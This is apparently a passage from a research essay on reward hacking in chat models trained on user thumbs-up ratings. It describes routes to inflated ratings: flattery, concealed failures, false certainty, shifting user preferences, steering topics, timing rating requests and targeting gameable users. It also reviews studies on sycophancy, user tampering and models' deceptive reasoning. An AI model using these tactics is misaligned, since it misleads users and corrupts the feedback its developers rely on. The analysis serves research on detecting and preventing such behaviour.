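A system that could improve everything at once would have no reason to neglect the hidden part. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, assume instead that effort is limited. They adapt a 1991 economic model by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which employees neglect the duties that nobody measures. A policy divides a fixed budget of effort among several qualities of its replies, and each further unit spent on a quality improves it by less. The developer values quality $i$ at $w_i$, while the evaluation rewards it at $r_i$, or not at all if it goes unmeasured. The policy then behaves as if the weight were

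$$\tilde w_i=\lambda r_i+(1-\lambda)w_i,$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the extent to which its behaviour follows the evaluation instead of the developer's aims. Wang and Huang call the ratio $\tilde w_i/w_i$ a distortion index. It is lowest for unmeasured qualities, and they prove that these never get more effort than the developer would want and generally get less.

Suppose a developer gives polish and fact-checking a weight of 1 each, but users' ratings reward only polish, also with a weight of 1. Let $\lambda$ be 0.5, and let each quality grow with the square root of the effort spent on it. The developer would like effort to be split evenly, but the policy acts on weights of 1 for polish and 0.5 for fact-checking, so it spends 80 per cent of its effort on polish. Wang and Huang also say that a measured quality gets too much effort when its index is above 1 and too little when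 it is below. This can't be true in general, because the qualities share a fixed amount of effort and only their relative weights matter. If ratings rewarded polish at 0.8, its index would be 0.9, but it would still get 76 per cent of the effort, well above the half the developer wants.

A compliment also raises the rating more for the effort than checking a legal citation does, because the compliment takes six words and the check may take several searches. As assistants gain tools, it becomes harder for a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down to reflect the parts of an answer's quality that users can't see. Five tools can form 10 pairs and twenty can form 190, and in any pair one tool may pass the wrong input to the other.

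Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking is a structural result, not a bug that developers can fix. Their model supports a narrower claim, that effort will be lopsided for a given budget. But budgets grow, so a new, lopsided system can still beat an older, balanced one on every quality. An answer gets worse only if the rating pulls effort away from something the answer needs or rewards something harmful.

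### Routes to a better rating

Flattery raises $n$. For example, a student asks for an honest opinion of a poem whose metre breaks down halfway through, and the model tells her she has a distinctive voice. A model can learn to do this without anyone rewarding flattery on purpose. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) describes the usual mechanism, in which agreement with the user tends to go together with high ratings, so the reward model learns it as a feature of good replies. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces the bias from the comparison data into the learned reward and then into the policy.

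*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* also argues that no amount of preference data can remove the problem. This is true if raters prefer agreement, because more ratings will then show the same preference. But if the better replies in the data just happened to agree with the user, adding examples where the better reply disagrees would help separate agreement from quality.

When a model conceals failure, it raises $\hat h$ without changing $h$. For example, suppose an assistant merges two spreadsheets, can't read 40 of the rows, leaves them out and reports a total. It hasn't said anything false about the missing rows, and the user has no reason to look for them. A model can also hide failures in ordinary web searches. Lang and colleagues point out that ChatGPT's users rate its answers without seeing the online material it drew on.

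A model can also get a higher rating by making the user feel certain. Suppose a tenant asks whether her landlord may keep the deposit. The accurate answer depends on a clause she hasn't quoted, so a careful assistant asks for it. A less careful one replies that the landlord has no right to the money and offers to draft a firm letter. She feels relieved and gives a thumbs-up, days before the landlord points to the clause. A chatbot that hedged everything would be useless to her, but when she rates an answer, she can't tell whether its confidence is warranted.

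Changing what the user wants usually takes longer. Suppose someone practising Spanish hopes to hold a conversation by the summer. Her chatbot drifts towards easy vocabulary games with a lot of praise, she comes to like the games, and her ratings go up. The ratings are sincere, but by August she still can't hold a simple conversation. Preferences that change through use are hard to judge, even in principle. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) argues that any system trained over long periods has a direct incentive to shift people's preferences so that they are easier to satisfy.

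Some topics earn praise more easily than others, so a model can raise its ratings by steering conversations towards them. For example, a user might ask how to register for sales tax, and the chatbot might call starting a business a brave step and ask how she chose the name. The reply is friendly and contains no errors, but it doesn't answer her question. Steering can also hide a failure. In an example from Williams and colleagues, a booking assistant whose tool has just returned an error asks the user whether she really wants to visit New York in this weather.

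Finally, a system can raise its rating by choosing when to ask for one. Suppose 60 per cent of chats go well and get approval 90 per cent of the time, while the rest get it 30 per cent of the time. Asking after every chat gives an average approval of 66 per cent. A chatbot that asks only after the user has written "perfect, thanks" can approach 90 per cent without improving its answers. Asking users to rate code before they have run it works in much the same way.

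Each of these has an honest counterpart: praise for a good poem, a firm answer where the law is clear, a request for feedback once the work is done. The log records the same thumbs-up for the honest and dishonest versions.

### Why it pays to target a few users

It may seem that a trick which works on very few people would have little effect on training. The mathematics points the other way. Training usually treats each prompt as a separate decision and, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) set out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, maximises the average reward over prompts and replies:

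$$J(\pi)=\sum_x \rho(x)\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y).$$

Here $x$ is a context, meaning the user's message plus any history or profile, $\rho(x)$ is how often that context occurs, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives reply $y$ in it. Each context has its own term in the outer sum, so the policy can give the highest-reward reply in one context without lowering the reward in any other. The frequency $\rho(x)$ multiplies every reply's reward in that context by the same number, so it doesn't change which reply is best, even when the context is rare.

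Suppose 2 per cent of users are gameable. They give a thumbs-up to 90 per cent of flattering replies and 20 per cent of candid ones, while other users give a thumbs-up to 30 per cent of flattering replies and 70 per cent of candid ones.

| Policy | Approval from gameable users (2%) | Approval from the rest (98%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candour for all | 20% | 70% | 0.690 |
| Flattery for all | 90% | 30% | 0.312 |
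| Flattery for gameable users only | 90% | 70% | 0.704 |

Flattering everybody would lower average approval so much that any test would catch it. Flattering only the gameable users raises average approval above that of candour, but by only 1.4 percentage points, even though approval among those users more than quadruples. An A/B test with about 17,000 ratings on each side would have a good chance of detecting the difference, and would favour the targeted version. If candid replies score 0.8 for usefulness and flattering ones 0.5, average usefulness falls from 0.800 to 0.794, which few developers would notice even if they could measure it.

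The KL penalty gives the minority no special protection either, because it is also an average over contexts. If the reference model flatters gameable users in 1 per cent of its replies to them, the best policy flatters them in about 92 per cent at $\beta=0.1$ and only 4 per cent at $\beta=0.5$. However, the stronger penalty also limits genuine improvements.

Three things weaken the result in practice. The formula assumes that the policy can tell the contexts apart, and often there is no cue to who is gameable. If $q$ is the chance that a particular user is gameable, flattering her pays when

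$$0.9q+0.3(1-q)>0.2q+0.7(1-q),$$

which means when $q$ is above about 36 per cent. The starting figure is 2 per cent, so a cue has to be more than 28 times as common among gameable users as among others. A single warm greeting won't do that. A stored memory that the user asks the chatbot before every decision might.

Shared parameters also make it harder for a model to target gameable users. The model uses the same parameters in every context, so an update that makes it flatter one user also makes it slightly more likely to flatter others. If each update affected all users equally, the push towards candour from other users ($0.98\times0.4$) would be 28 times as strong as the push towards flattery from gameable users ($0.02\times0.7$). Targeting can develop only as the model learns to distinguish the two groups, which should be easier for larger models with more information about each user.

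Exploration is limited too, because training can reinforce only the replies that the policy produces. If the policy flatters a gameable user once in a thousand replies, and such users account for 2 per cent of traffic, a run on a million replies contains about 20 examples. These obstacles didn't prevent targeting in training experiments by Williams and colleagues, where only 2 per cent of the simulated users were gameable and the method explored only by random sampling. They expect a lower risk of targeting with paid annotators, because the model usually has no information about who will judge its replies. Annotators who chat with the model themselves are an exception, because their messages reveal something about their tastes.

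### When a proxy can be hacked at all

A proxy reward, such as a user rating, can sometimes leave out part of what matters without doing harm. Under the strict definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), a proxy is hackable if there are any two policies that it ranks in the opposite order to the true reward. In the paper's first example, a robot cleans a house with three equally important rooms. If its reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is not hackable, because no choice of rooms that scores higher is worse for the owner. If its reward counts only the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning both of the other rooms, which the owner would prefer.

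This changes once policies can choose at random, as language models do. Suppose a chatbot can give an excellent answer worth 1, a decent one worth 0.6 or a useless one worth 0, and users give a thumbs-up only to excellent answers. The rating never ranks a worse answer above a better one. But a model that gives excellent answers half the time and useless ones the other half gets a thumbs-up on 50 per cent of its answers, which have an average value of 0.5. A model that always gives decent answers has a higher average value, 0.6, but gets no thumbs-up, so training on thumbs-up favours the first model.

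Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. Over the set of all policies, including those that choose at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every pair of policies exactly as the true reward does, or gives every policy the same score. The same holds among only the policies that already do well on the proxy. But for any finite list of policies that differ in behaviour, there is always an unhackable proxy that isn't just a copy of the true reward. This is somewhat reassuring for a developer who uses ratings to choose among five finished versions, although the theorem doesn't show that thumbs-up is such a proxy.

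The definition is deliberately strict. A single reversed pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if training would never come near either one, and Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy won't necessarily be hacked. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical standard. For a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some base policy, it counts a policy as reward hacking if training on the proxy leaves its true reward below the base policy's. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also calls this definition the less strict of the two.

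This standard suits a developer who wants to know whether training did more harm than good overall, but it can miss targeted harm. If training lowered usefulness by 0.3 for each gameable user and raised it by 0.01 for everyone else, the average would rise from 0.800 to about 0.804, so by this standard no hacking would have occurred.

### Influencing the source of the ratings

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes gaming, which exploits a reward function as it stands, from tampering, which interferes with the process that produces the reward. The distinction is much like the one between padding an answer and flattering the user. Interfering with the feedback that trains the reward function is called feedback tampering.

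Everitt and colleagues ask when tampering becomes an instrumental goal, meaning a way to get reward. The system must be able to tamper, and tampering must raise the reward it observes. In one of their small grid worlds, the user wants diamonds, not rocks, but the agent can step on tiles that change what counts as reward. The best strategy for an ordinary agent is to switch on the reward for both and collect everything. They draw such problems as causal diagrams, in which influencing the user's judgement can be an instrumental goal only if a path leads from the system's actions through that judgement to its reward. A chatbot trained on its users' ratings has such a path by design, so influencing their judgement may be an instrumental goal for it.

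Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, argue that user tampering is separate from reward tampering. In an article recommender, the reward function is a fixed rule, such as one point per click. The user is part of the environment, and her interests determine what happens after each recommendation. Several remedies for reward tampering assume that what the user wants doesn't affect what the system observes next, but it does when the system observes her clicks.

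When a chat model can influence the users who rate it depends on how their ratings are used. If a thumbs-up is itself the reward, the user is part of the environment, as in a recommender, and the policy can influence them during training. If the company first trains a reward model, the policy can't influence anyone while it trains against that fixed model. The influence comes between training rounds, when flattered users supply the ratings for the next round.

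Kasirzadeh and Evans also simulated user tampering. Their recommender chose 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned a point for each click. They built in a polarising effect, so that users who saw articles from the opposing side became more likely to click on their own side's. With left-wing users, the trained system used roughly the first quarter of the session to learn their views. It then spent a quarter showing them mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked, and the second half collecting clicks on left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users and showed centrists, whom it couldn't polarise, what they already liked. Because the polarising effect was built in, the simulation is weak evidence about real readers, but it shows that an ordinary learning algorithm can find a way to influence users that sacrifices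 clicks early to gain more later.

A system may also have an incentive of this kind and not act on it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies how an algorithm changes its own future data. A news recommender can predict clicks more accurately by learning more about its readers. It can also make its readers more predictable, either by changing what they like or by driving away those who are hard to predict. An incentive is present if the behaviour would improve performance, revealed if the training method could learn to exploit it, and pursued if the system does exploit it.

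An agent trained only on immediate reward should not discover incentives for slow influence. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating takes away half a point now and adds a full point in the next round. Agents trained only for immediate reward nearly always declined to cooperate, as intended. But when the researchers trained many agents side by side and regularly replaced the worst with copies of the best, the agents often learned to cooperate, even though each one still learned only from its immediate reward. In a toy news recommender, the same procedure made readers' interests drift faster and further.

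Suppose a chat company trains several versions of a model on single replies, then keeps the one with the best ratings or retention a month later. This selection can favour a version that changes its users, even if no version plans beyond its next message.

### Does manipulation require intent?

It sounds odd to say that a program manipulated someone without planning to. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) find that definitions of manipulation draw on four elements: an incentive to influence the person, intent, covertness and harm. Scholars disagree about intent. The philosopher Daniel Susser and his co-authors define manipulation as intentional, covert influence that exploits weaknesses in how someone decides. For Marcia Baron, a manipulator must be pursuing some aim and be reckless about how she achieves it, but needn't think of what she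 is doing as manipulation.

Feedback gaming as defined here doesn't require intent, because training on ratings reinforces whatever scored well and can produce the behaviour without anything like a plan. The user with the collapsing metre gets the same bad advice whether or not the chatbot planned its compliment, and the developer can remove the incentive without knowing if it did.

Intent matters for predicting what a system will do next. Carroll and colleagues count a behaviour as intended if one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. One test they discuss is whether the system adapts when its actions start to have different effects. Suppose a user announces that she gives a thumbs-down to compliments. A chatbot that flatters out of habit may keep complimenting her, while one that plans to win her approval will stop, and may start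 praising her for disliking flattery instead. If the developer then penalises praise, the habit weakens, but the planner looks for another way to win her approval.

Williams and colleagues trained models on gameable ratings and examined their written reasoning, which nearly always justified harmful replies as good for the user, sometimes alongside an explicit plan to deceive her. They don't treat this as proof of intent, since written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its reply. Carroll and colleagues add that developers remain responsible for the safety of their systems whether or not a model intends to deceive. Baron's standard seems to fit the developers better than the model, because a company that knows its ratings reward flattery and trains on them anyway is reckless about the means.

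### Most high ratings are earned

One could object that these cases are exceptions, since people mostly give a thumbs-up because an answer helped them. In the invented case, 98 per cent of users reward candour, and a developer who trained on their ratings would get a more candid system for nearly everyone. Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that developers had usually avoided reward hacking in practice, with some care.

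The objection is right about most ratings, and probably about most of the improvement early in training, when a model can still gain a lot by following instructions and writing clearly. But training responds to differences between replies. Once two replies are equally clear and both sound right, a compliment or a hidden error is more likely to explain the difference in their ratings. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments by other researchers in which the true reward rose along with the proxy for a while, then collapsed as the proxy kept rising. A late gain in approval therefore deserves more suspicion than an early one of the same size.

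Training can make a model less honest even when honest answers would earn nearly as high ratings. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared their recommender with a simple rule that tried sources at random for ten articles and then stuck with the one that had done best. The rule earned about as many clicks and was not designed to polarise anybody, yet the learning algorithm learned the polarising strategy each time they retrained it. In the invented case, a developer could avoid targeted flattery altogether and lose 1.4 points of approval, but she would have to know where those points came from.

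## Do people give higher ratings to answers that serve them worse?

The gaming argument assumes that people reward flattery and overlook hidden faults. But users might recognise flattery, or give an answer a lower rating once they find the error. Researchers can test this only by measuring both how people judged a reply and whether it helped them. Showing that people like agreeable chatbots is not enough, because an agreeable chatbot can also be helpful. If a study shows only that a chatbot gives bad advice, people may still dislike that advice, in which case their ratings would steer training away from it.

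### Advice about a quarrel

The clearest evidence concerns personal advice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first compared how often 11 models and human advisers took the side of the person asking for advice. The models approved of the person's actions "49% more often than humans". Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, a Korean article about the study, argues that this must mean 49 percentage points, because people approved 39 per cent of the time and the most approving model 94 per cent. The average model would then have approved in nearly nine out of ten cases.

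Cheng and colleagues also tested the models on about 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Most commenters on each post had blamed the writer, but the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time. The models also endorsed 47 per cent of a set of deceptive, immoral or illegal actions. These included forging a supervisor's signature, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*.

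The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. Some participants read about a conflict, saw a reply from either a sycophantic model or one told to be critical but polite, and answered as if they were the person in the story. Others discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. In the preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 800 people did this with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had made either sycophantic or non-sycophantic.

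A single conversation with the sycophantic AI made people more certain they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship. On one exploratory measure that Lee cites, the share who apologised or admitted fault fell from 75 to 50 per cent. Yet people rated the sycophantic replies higher for quality, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. Training a model on those ratings would therefore reward replies that make people less willing to apologise.

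One likely reason is that the sycophantic model mentioned the other person less often and wrote less about that person's point of view. A woman who has fallen out with her sister can't easily mark a reply down for ignoring her sister's side if the reply doesn't remind her of it. According to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence flatters users into bad behavior*, participants often described the flattering models as fair and honest.

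The Decoder reports that the researchers also compared a warm style with a neutral, machine-like one. Style made no significant difference to how people judged their own fault or to their willingness to resolve the conflict, so a friendlier tone doesn't explain the effect on their judgement. Style did have a moderate effect on their moral trust in the model. Telling people that the advice came from an AI didn't protect them from the effect on their judgement.

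The evidence that sycophantic answers harm people is weaker than the evidence that people prefer them, because these results mostly concern what people said they would do. In the reading experiment, the comparison model was critical, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic. Some participants may also have had nothing to apologise for. A woman whose partner bullies her, for example, may be better off with a chatbot that takes her side. But the sycophantic model took people's side whether or not they deserved it, so the extra certainty it gave them wasn't evidence that they were right.

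### Liking one chatbot and learning from another

*맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes a related experiment that Hall and Hart published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026. Each of the 438 participants chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated the participant's view, one challenged it, and the third was a popular model with no special instructions.

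People who talked to the validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more. They also wrote longer messages and explained their thinking in more depth, which Hall and Hart interpret as a sign of greater mental effort. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as the validating one on liking, enjoyment and effort.

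The experiment shows that the wording of the rating question can change which chatbot gets the higher rating. A company would favour the validating chatbot if it asked "Did you enjoy this conversation?" and the challenging one if it asked "Did you learn anything?" The experiment doesn't show that the challenging chatbot gave better advice, because the learning was self-reported and people may have written more only because they had to defend themselves.

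Asking users a more demanding question than whether they liked a reply doesn't always help, because sycophancy can distort that answer too. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* reports three experiments by Rathje and colleagues in which people discussed political issues such as gun control with a chatbot that either validated or questioned their views. Participants saw the validating chatbot as unbiased and the questioning one as highly biased. A company that asked its users which replies were balanced would probably get the same ranking as if it had asked which ones they liked.

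### A more accurate assistant with lower ratings

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested whether people like an assistant less when it is harder to talk out of a correct answer. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini four personas. The "objective" persona was told to put accuracy before agreement and to hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. The "soft-sycophantic" persona was told to affirm the user before gently raising any concern, and the "hard-sycophantic" persona was told never to say that the user was wrong. The baseline had no extra instructions.

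Naveed and Fain first ran the personas through standard tests. In one, a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer. In another, two people in a quarrel each gave their own side, and the test measured how often the model told both that they were not to blame.

| Persona | Accuracy after repeated pressure | Accepts the user's framing | Clears both sides of a quarrel | Average gain in email score (0–5 scale) |
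|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 20.3% | 19.4% | 0.34 |
| Baseline | 59.6% | 50.5% | 24.6% | 0.29 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 44.7% | 58.8% | 40.7% | 0.32 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 8.7% | 71.6% | 62.7% | 0.24 |

The personas hardly differed in knowledge. On neutral questions with no pressure from a user, all four scored between 53 and 54.4 per cent.

In the first user study, 200 people each talked with one persona about content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. On five-point scales, they rated the objective persona 0.78 points lower than the baseline for respect (95 per cent confidence interval 0.53 to 1.03), 0.64 lower for satisfaction (0.39 to 0.90) and 0.52 lower for trust (0.25 to 0.78). The objective persona also scored significantly lower than both sycophantic personas on respect and satisfaction. Neither sycophantic persona scored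 significantly higher than the baseline on any measure.

Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on factual questions but collected ratings in policy discussions, which had no answer key, so their results don't show that people preferred false answers. Participants never saw the objective persona keep a correct answer while another persona gave in. The objective persona was also instructed to skip unnecessary praise, be brief and push back directly, so people may have disliked its manner more than its independence. It was instructed to be respectful too, but it scored 3.66 out of 5 for respect, against 4.47 for the hard-sycophantic persona, which suggests that this instruction wasn't enough.

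The discussions showed little sign of harm. People changed their opinion ratings in about 37 per cent of them, with no significant difference between personas. Confidence fell in 13.9 per cent of discussions with the objective persona and 3.6 per cent of those with the baseline. The evidence for a difference across all four personas weakened after Naveed and Fain corrected for multiple tests. A drop in confidence could also be a benefit if the person had been overconfident.

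A second study, with 198 other people, tested whether the persona affected the quality of their work. Participants drafted two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about a noisy neighbour. They got at least two rounds of feedback from a persona instructed not to write the email for them. People who worked with the objective persona added about 15 words on average, compared with 9 for the baseline and 7 for the soft-sycophantic one. But the final emails were about equally good. After adjusting for the first draft, a language model's scores for them differed from the baseline by less than 0.05 points on a five-point scale, with a margin of error of about 0.15. These were easy tasks, and sycophantic feedback may do more damage on harder ones, such as writing a business plan.

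*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* also gives some reassurance, reporting that participants did not prefer greater sycophancy and that the chatbots' advice made their choices less polarised. In the experiment, 1,500 people made decisions across 30 tasks with chatbots that varied in sycophancy, defined as offering more considerations for the participant's initial leaning than against it. A user choosing between two options may have more use for counterarguments than one who wants support after a quarrel.

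These results and those of Hall and Hart suggest that users penalise disagreement more than they reward extra praise. People rated a critical chatbot below an ordinary one, but making the ordinary one more agreeable raised its ratings little or not at all. Training on such ratings would then make a critical model about as agreeable as an ordinary one, but not much more so. However, Naveed and Fain's ratings wouldn't discourage further sycophancy either, because satisfaction didn't change significantly between the baseline and the hard-sycophantic persona, even though accuracy under pressure fell by 51 points. Ordinary models are also already quite sycophantic, perhaps because earlier training on human judgements made them more flattering until further flattery no longer improved their ratings.

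### Thumbs-up in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied ratings that people chose to give Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, whereas experiments ask people to rate a chatbot they were assigned. They looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning a risk that the user would come to believe something false, adopt moral judgements that weren't really her own, or act against her own values. For example, Claude might confirm a user's belief that her colleagues are spying on her, declare her boyfriend a narcissist, or write a break-up message that she sends unchanged.

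To measure how common this was, the team analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 graded each risk as none, mild, moderate or severe. Its grade was within one level of the human label more than 95 per cent of the time, a loose standard on a four-level scale. A severe risk of false beliefs appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent). A moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those on software development.

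For the ratings, the team used a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms had a higher share of thumbs-up than the sample as a whole. The pattern was similar across subject areas, so it doesn't arise only because people rate conversations about some subjects, such as romantic relationships, more generously.

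The ratings were different when the conversation contained signs that harm had already happened. If users had taken on a false belief, the thumbs-up rate was still above average. If they had acted against their values or adopted a moral judgement that wasn't theirs, the rate was well below average, and many of these users expressed regret. Some had sent a message Claude drafted and then wrote that "it wasn't me". Users mark down harm when they notice it, but someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy usually doesn't know that anything has gone wrong. Most such users still held the belief at the end of the conversation.

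In 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential for false beliefs, the most common cause was sycophantic validation, while outright invention was rare. Typically, a user brought a suspicion and asked whether it was crazy. Claude endorsed it, in some cases with words such as "CONFIRMED". The user took this as proof, added another suspicion and asked again. The risk grew over the course of most of these conversations, and users seldom checked the claims against reality. The risk was steadier in conversations about right and wrong, where people returned to ask for a verdict on the same situation. A user who gives a thumbs-up after Claude has endorsed her suspicions is partly approving her own theory.

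These data can't show that validation caused the higher ratings, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more candid reply. Each rating also covers the whole conversation, so a user may have given it for something else Claude did well. Selection could also contribute if users who get pushback leave without rating.

These risks also became more common in rated conversations over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Newer models may have contributed, as may changes in who rates conversations and what people are willing to tell a chatbot. Sharma, McCain and colleagues suggest that as models make fewer basic mistakes, people may leave fewer thumbs-down ratings for them, so personal conversations make up more of the rated ones. If so, fixing basic mistakes would leave developers relying more on ratings of personal conversations, which are the hardest to interpret.

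The team also tested whether a preference model, the same kind of model as a reward model, would favour such replies. They chose 360 invented prompts that were likely to draw out disempowering answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each, and selected the reply the preference model scored highest from increasingly large groups. If the model favoured disempowering replies, they should have become more common among the selected replies as the groups grew, but their share changed little. The preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, evidently neither favoured disempowering replies, as users appeared to, nor selected against them.

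### What raters chose in the training data

Paid raters raised similar doubts before companies relied much on users. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 pairs of replies from a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful reply. GPT-4 compared the two replies in each pair on 23 features, such as how truthful or empathetic they were and whether they matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted

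$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i\phi_i\Big),$$

where $\phi_i$ is 1 if reply $A$ has more of feature $i$, −1 if $B$ has more and 0 if they are equal. The weight $\alpha_i$ shows how much raters cared about that feature, and $\sigma$ is the same curve as in the Bradley–Terry model. No single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points, roughly from 50 to 56 per cent. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest, but raters also rewarded truthfulness.

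In a second test, crowdworkers saw a message stating one of 266 misconceptions and chose between a persuasive reply that agreed with it and a reply that explained the error. They usually chose the correct reply, but less often when the misconception was harder to spot. They couldn't look anything up, and they didn't hold the misconception themselves, so the experiment shows that a well-written falsehood can fool a neutral judge but doesn't measure how much people enjoy being told they are right.

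The preference model for Claude 2 scored a sycophantic reply higher than a correction that gave no explanation 95 per cent of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the model usually scored the correction higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic reply higher 45 per cent of the time.

In the Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) objected that such comparisons often count all agreement as sycophancy. If the user is right, the better reply should agree with her. They therefore separated valid claims from invalid ones and used a language model to score how strongly each reply endorsed the claim. They covered three datasets: HH-RLHF, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues had used; Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on two replies to their own prompt; and Community Alignment,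 with annotators from five countries.

The gap in the table is the percentage of pairs in which the more agreeable reply was preferred, minus the percentage in which the less agreeable one was.

| Dataset | More agreeable reply won | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable reply won | Gap | Gap for valid factual claims | Gap for invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
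| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often greatest where agreement is appropriate. This is evidence against the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter. They also found that personalisation and the criteria used by automated judges increased inappropriate agreement.

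This is the best evidence against a general taste for flattery. It fits HH-RLHF and Community Alignment well, but it fits Chatbot Arena less well. In Chatbot Arena, the gap was 23.4 points for invalid moral claims and 19.6 for contested ones, both larger than the gap for valid factual claims. Chatbot Arena is also the dataset most like ratings in a live product, because its voters judge replies to their own messages. Someone who asks whether he was right to read his girlfriend's texts has a stake in the answer that a crowdworker lacks, and that may affect his vote, though the datasets also differ in their models, topics and instructions.

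The 23.4 figure may be imprecise. The study reported any category with more than 100 comparisons, and a category near that minimum would have a margin of error of about 13 points either way. The difference between low-stakes and high-stakes claims was also inconsistent, with the gap rising from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but falling from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

Training can turn a weak preference in the data into a large change in the model. In Chatbot Arena, the more agreeable reply won about 59 per cent of the comparisons that weren't ties. Suppose a reward model attributed all of this advantage to agreeableness. Under the Bradley–Terry model and a KL penalty with $\beta=0.1$, the best policy would multiply the odds of the more agreeable reply by $(28.4/19.8)^{10}$, or about 37. With $\beta=0.5$ the factor would be about 2, and with Community Alignment's figures it would be less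 than 3 even at $\beta=0.1$. These are upper estimates, because agreeable replies may win for other reasons, such as being clearer or more often correct.

### When ratings mislead, and for whom

Ratings seem least reliable when a user asks about her own conduct or beliefs, because she wants a particular answer and may not notice what the reply left out. People also find sycophancy somewhat harder to recognise in personal conversations. In the experiments behind *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, highly sycophantic chatbots scored 1.97 points higher than restrained ones for uncritical agreement in conversations about a moral question, but 1.53 points higher in personal conversations.

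Requests for help with software are different, since users can often run the code and see whether it works. But the low rate of disempowerment potential in these conversations doesn't prove that users rate them accurately, because the researchers were looking for distorted beliefs and values and would not have counted a security flaw that nobody had noticed.

Cheng and colleagues argue that anyone can be susceptible to sycophantic advice, including people who are neither vulnerable nor new to the technology. In the Claude conversations, though, both the potential for harm and signs of actual harm were generally more common when users were in distress, depended heavily on the chatbot, felt attached to it or treated it as an authority. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability. These users may especially need reassurance, so it is hard to tell from a thumbs-up whether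 an answer helped by comforting them or made things worse by agreeing with them.

In the Reddit discussions that Noshin and colleagues collected, some users lost motivation and began to doubt their work when they realised that their confidence rested on flattery. But one commenter defended a person going through a divorce who had found ChatGPT's therapy helpful, even though it never challenged her. If that support got her through a bad month, a high rating from her would be accurate, and a developer who treated all validation as a fault would have deprived her of useful support.

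People also want different things from a chatbot. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, participants who picked the challenging chatbot were more likely than those who picked the sycophantic one to say that their choice gave the most objective advice. An average rating combines both groups, so it can't show what either group was rewarding.

Chatbot replies can harm people who never rate them. When Claude risked giving users false beliefs, those beliefs were most often about what someone else was thinking or feeling. Part of the harm falls on that other person, such as a sister who doesn't get an apology, or a boyfriend whom the chatbot called a narcissist after hearing only one side of the story. Ratings would miss this harm even if they perfectly reflected the user's own interests.

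## What do models learn when trained on ratings that can be gamed?

Even if some users reward harmful replies, a model trained on their ratings may not learn to give such replies. Its earlier safety training may prevent this, or the harmful replies may be too rare for further training to reinforce. Williams and colleagues tested what a model learns by training it on gameable ratings from simulated users. They did not use real people because the experiment would be expensive and, for topics such as drug addiction, hard to justify.

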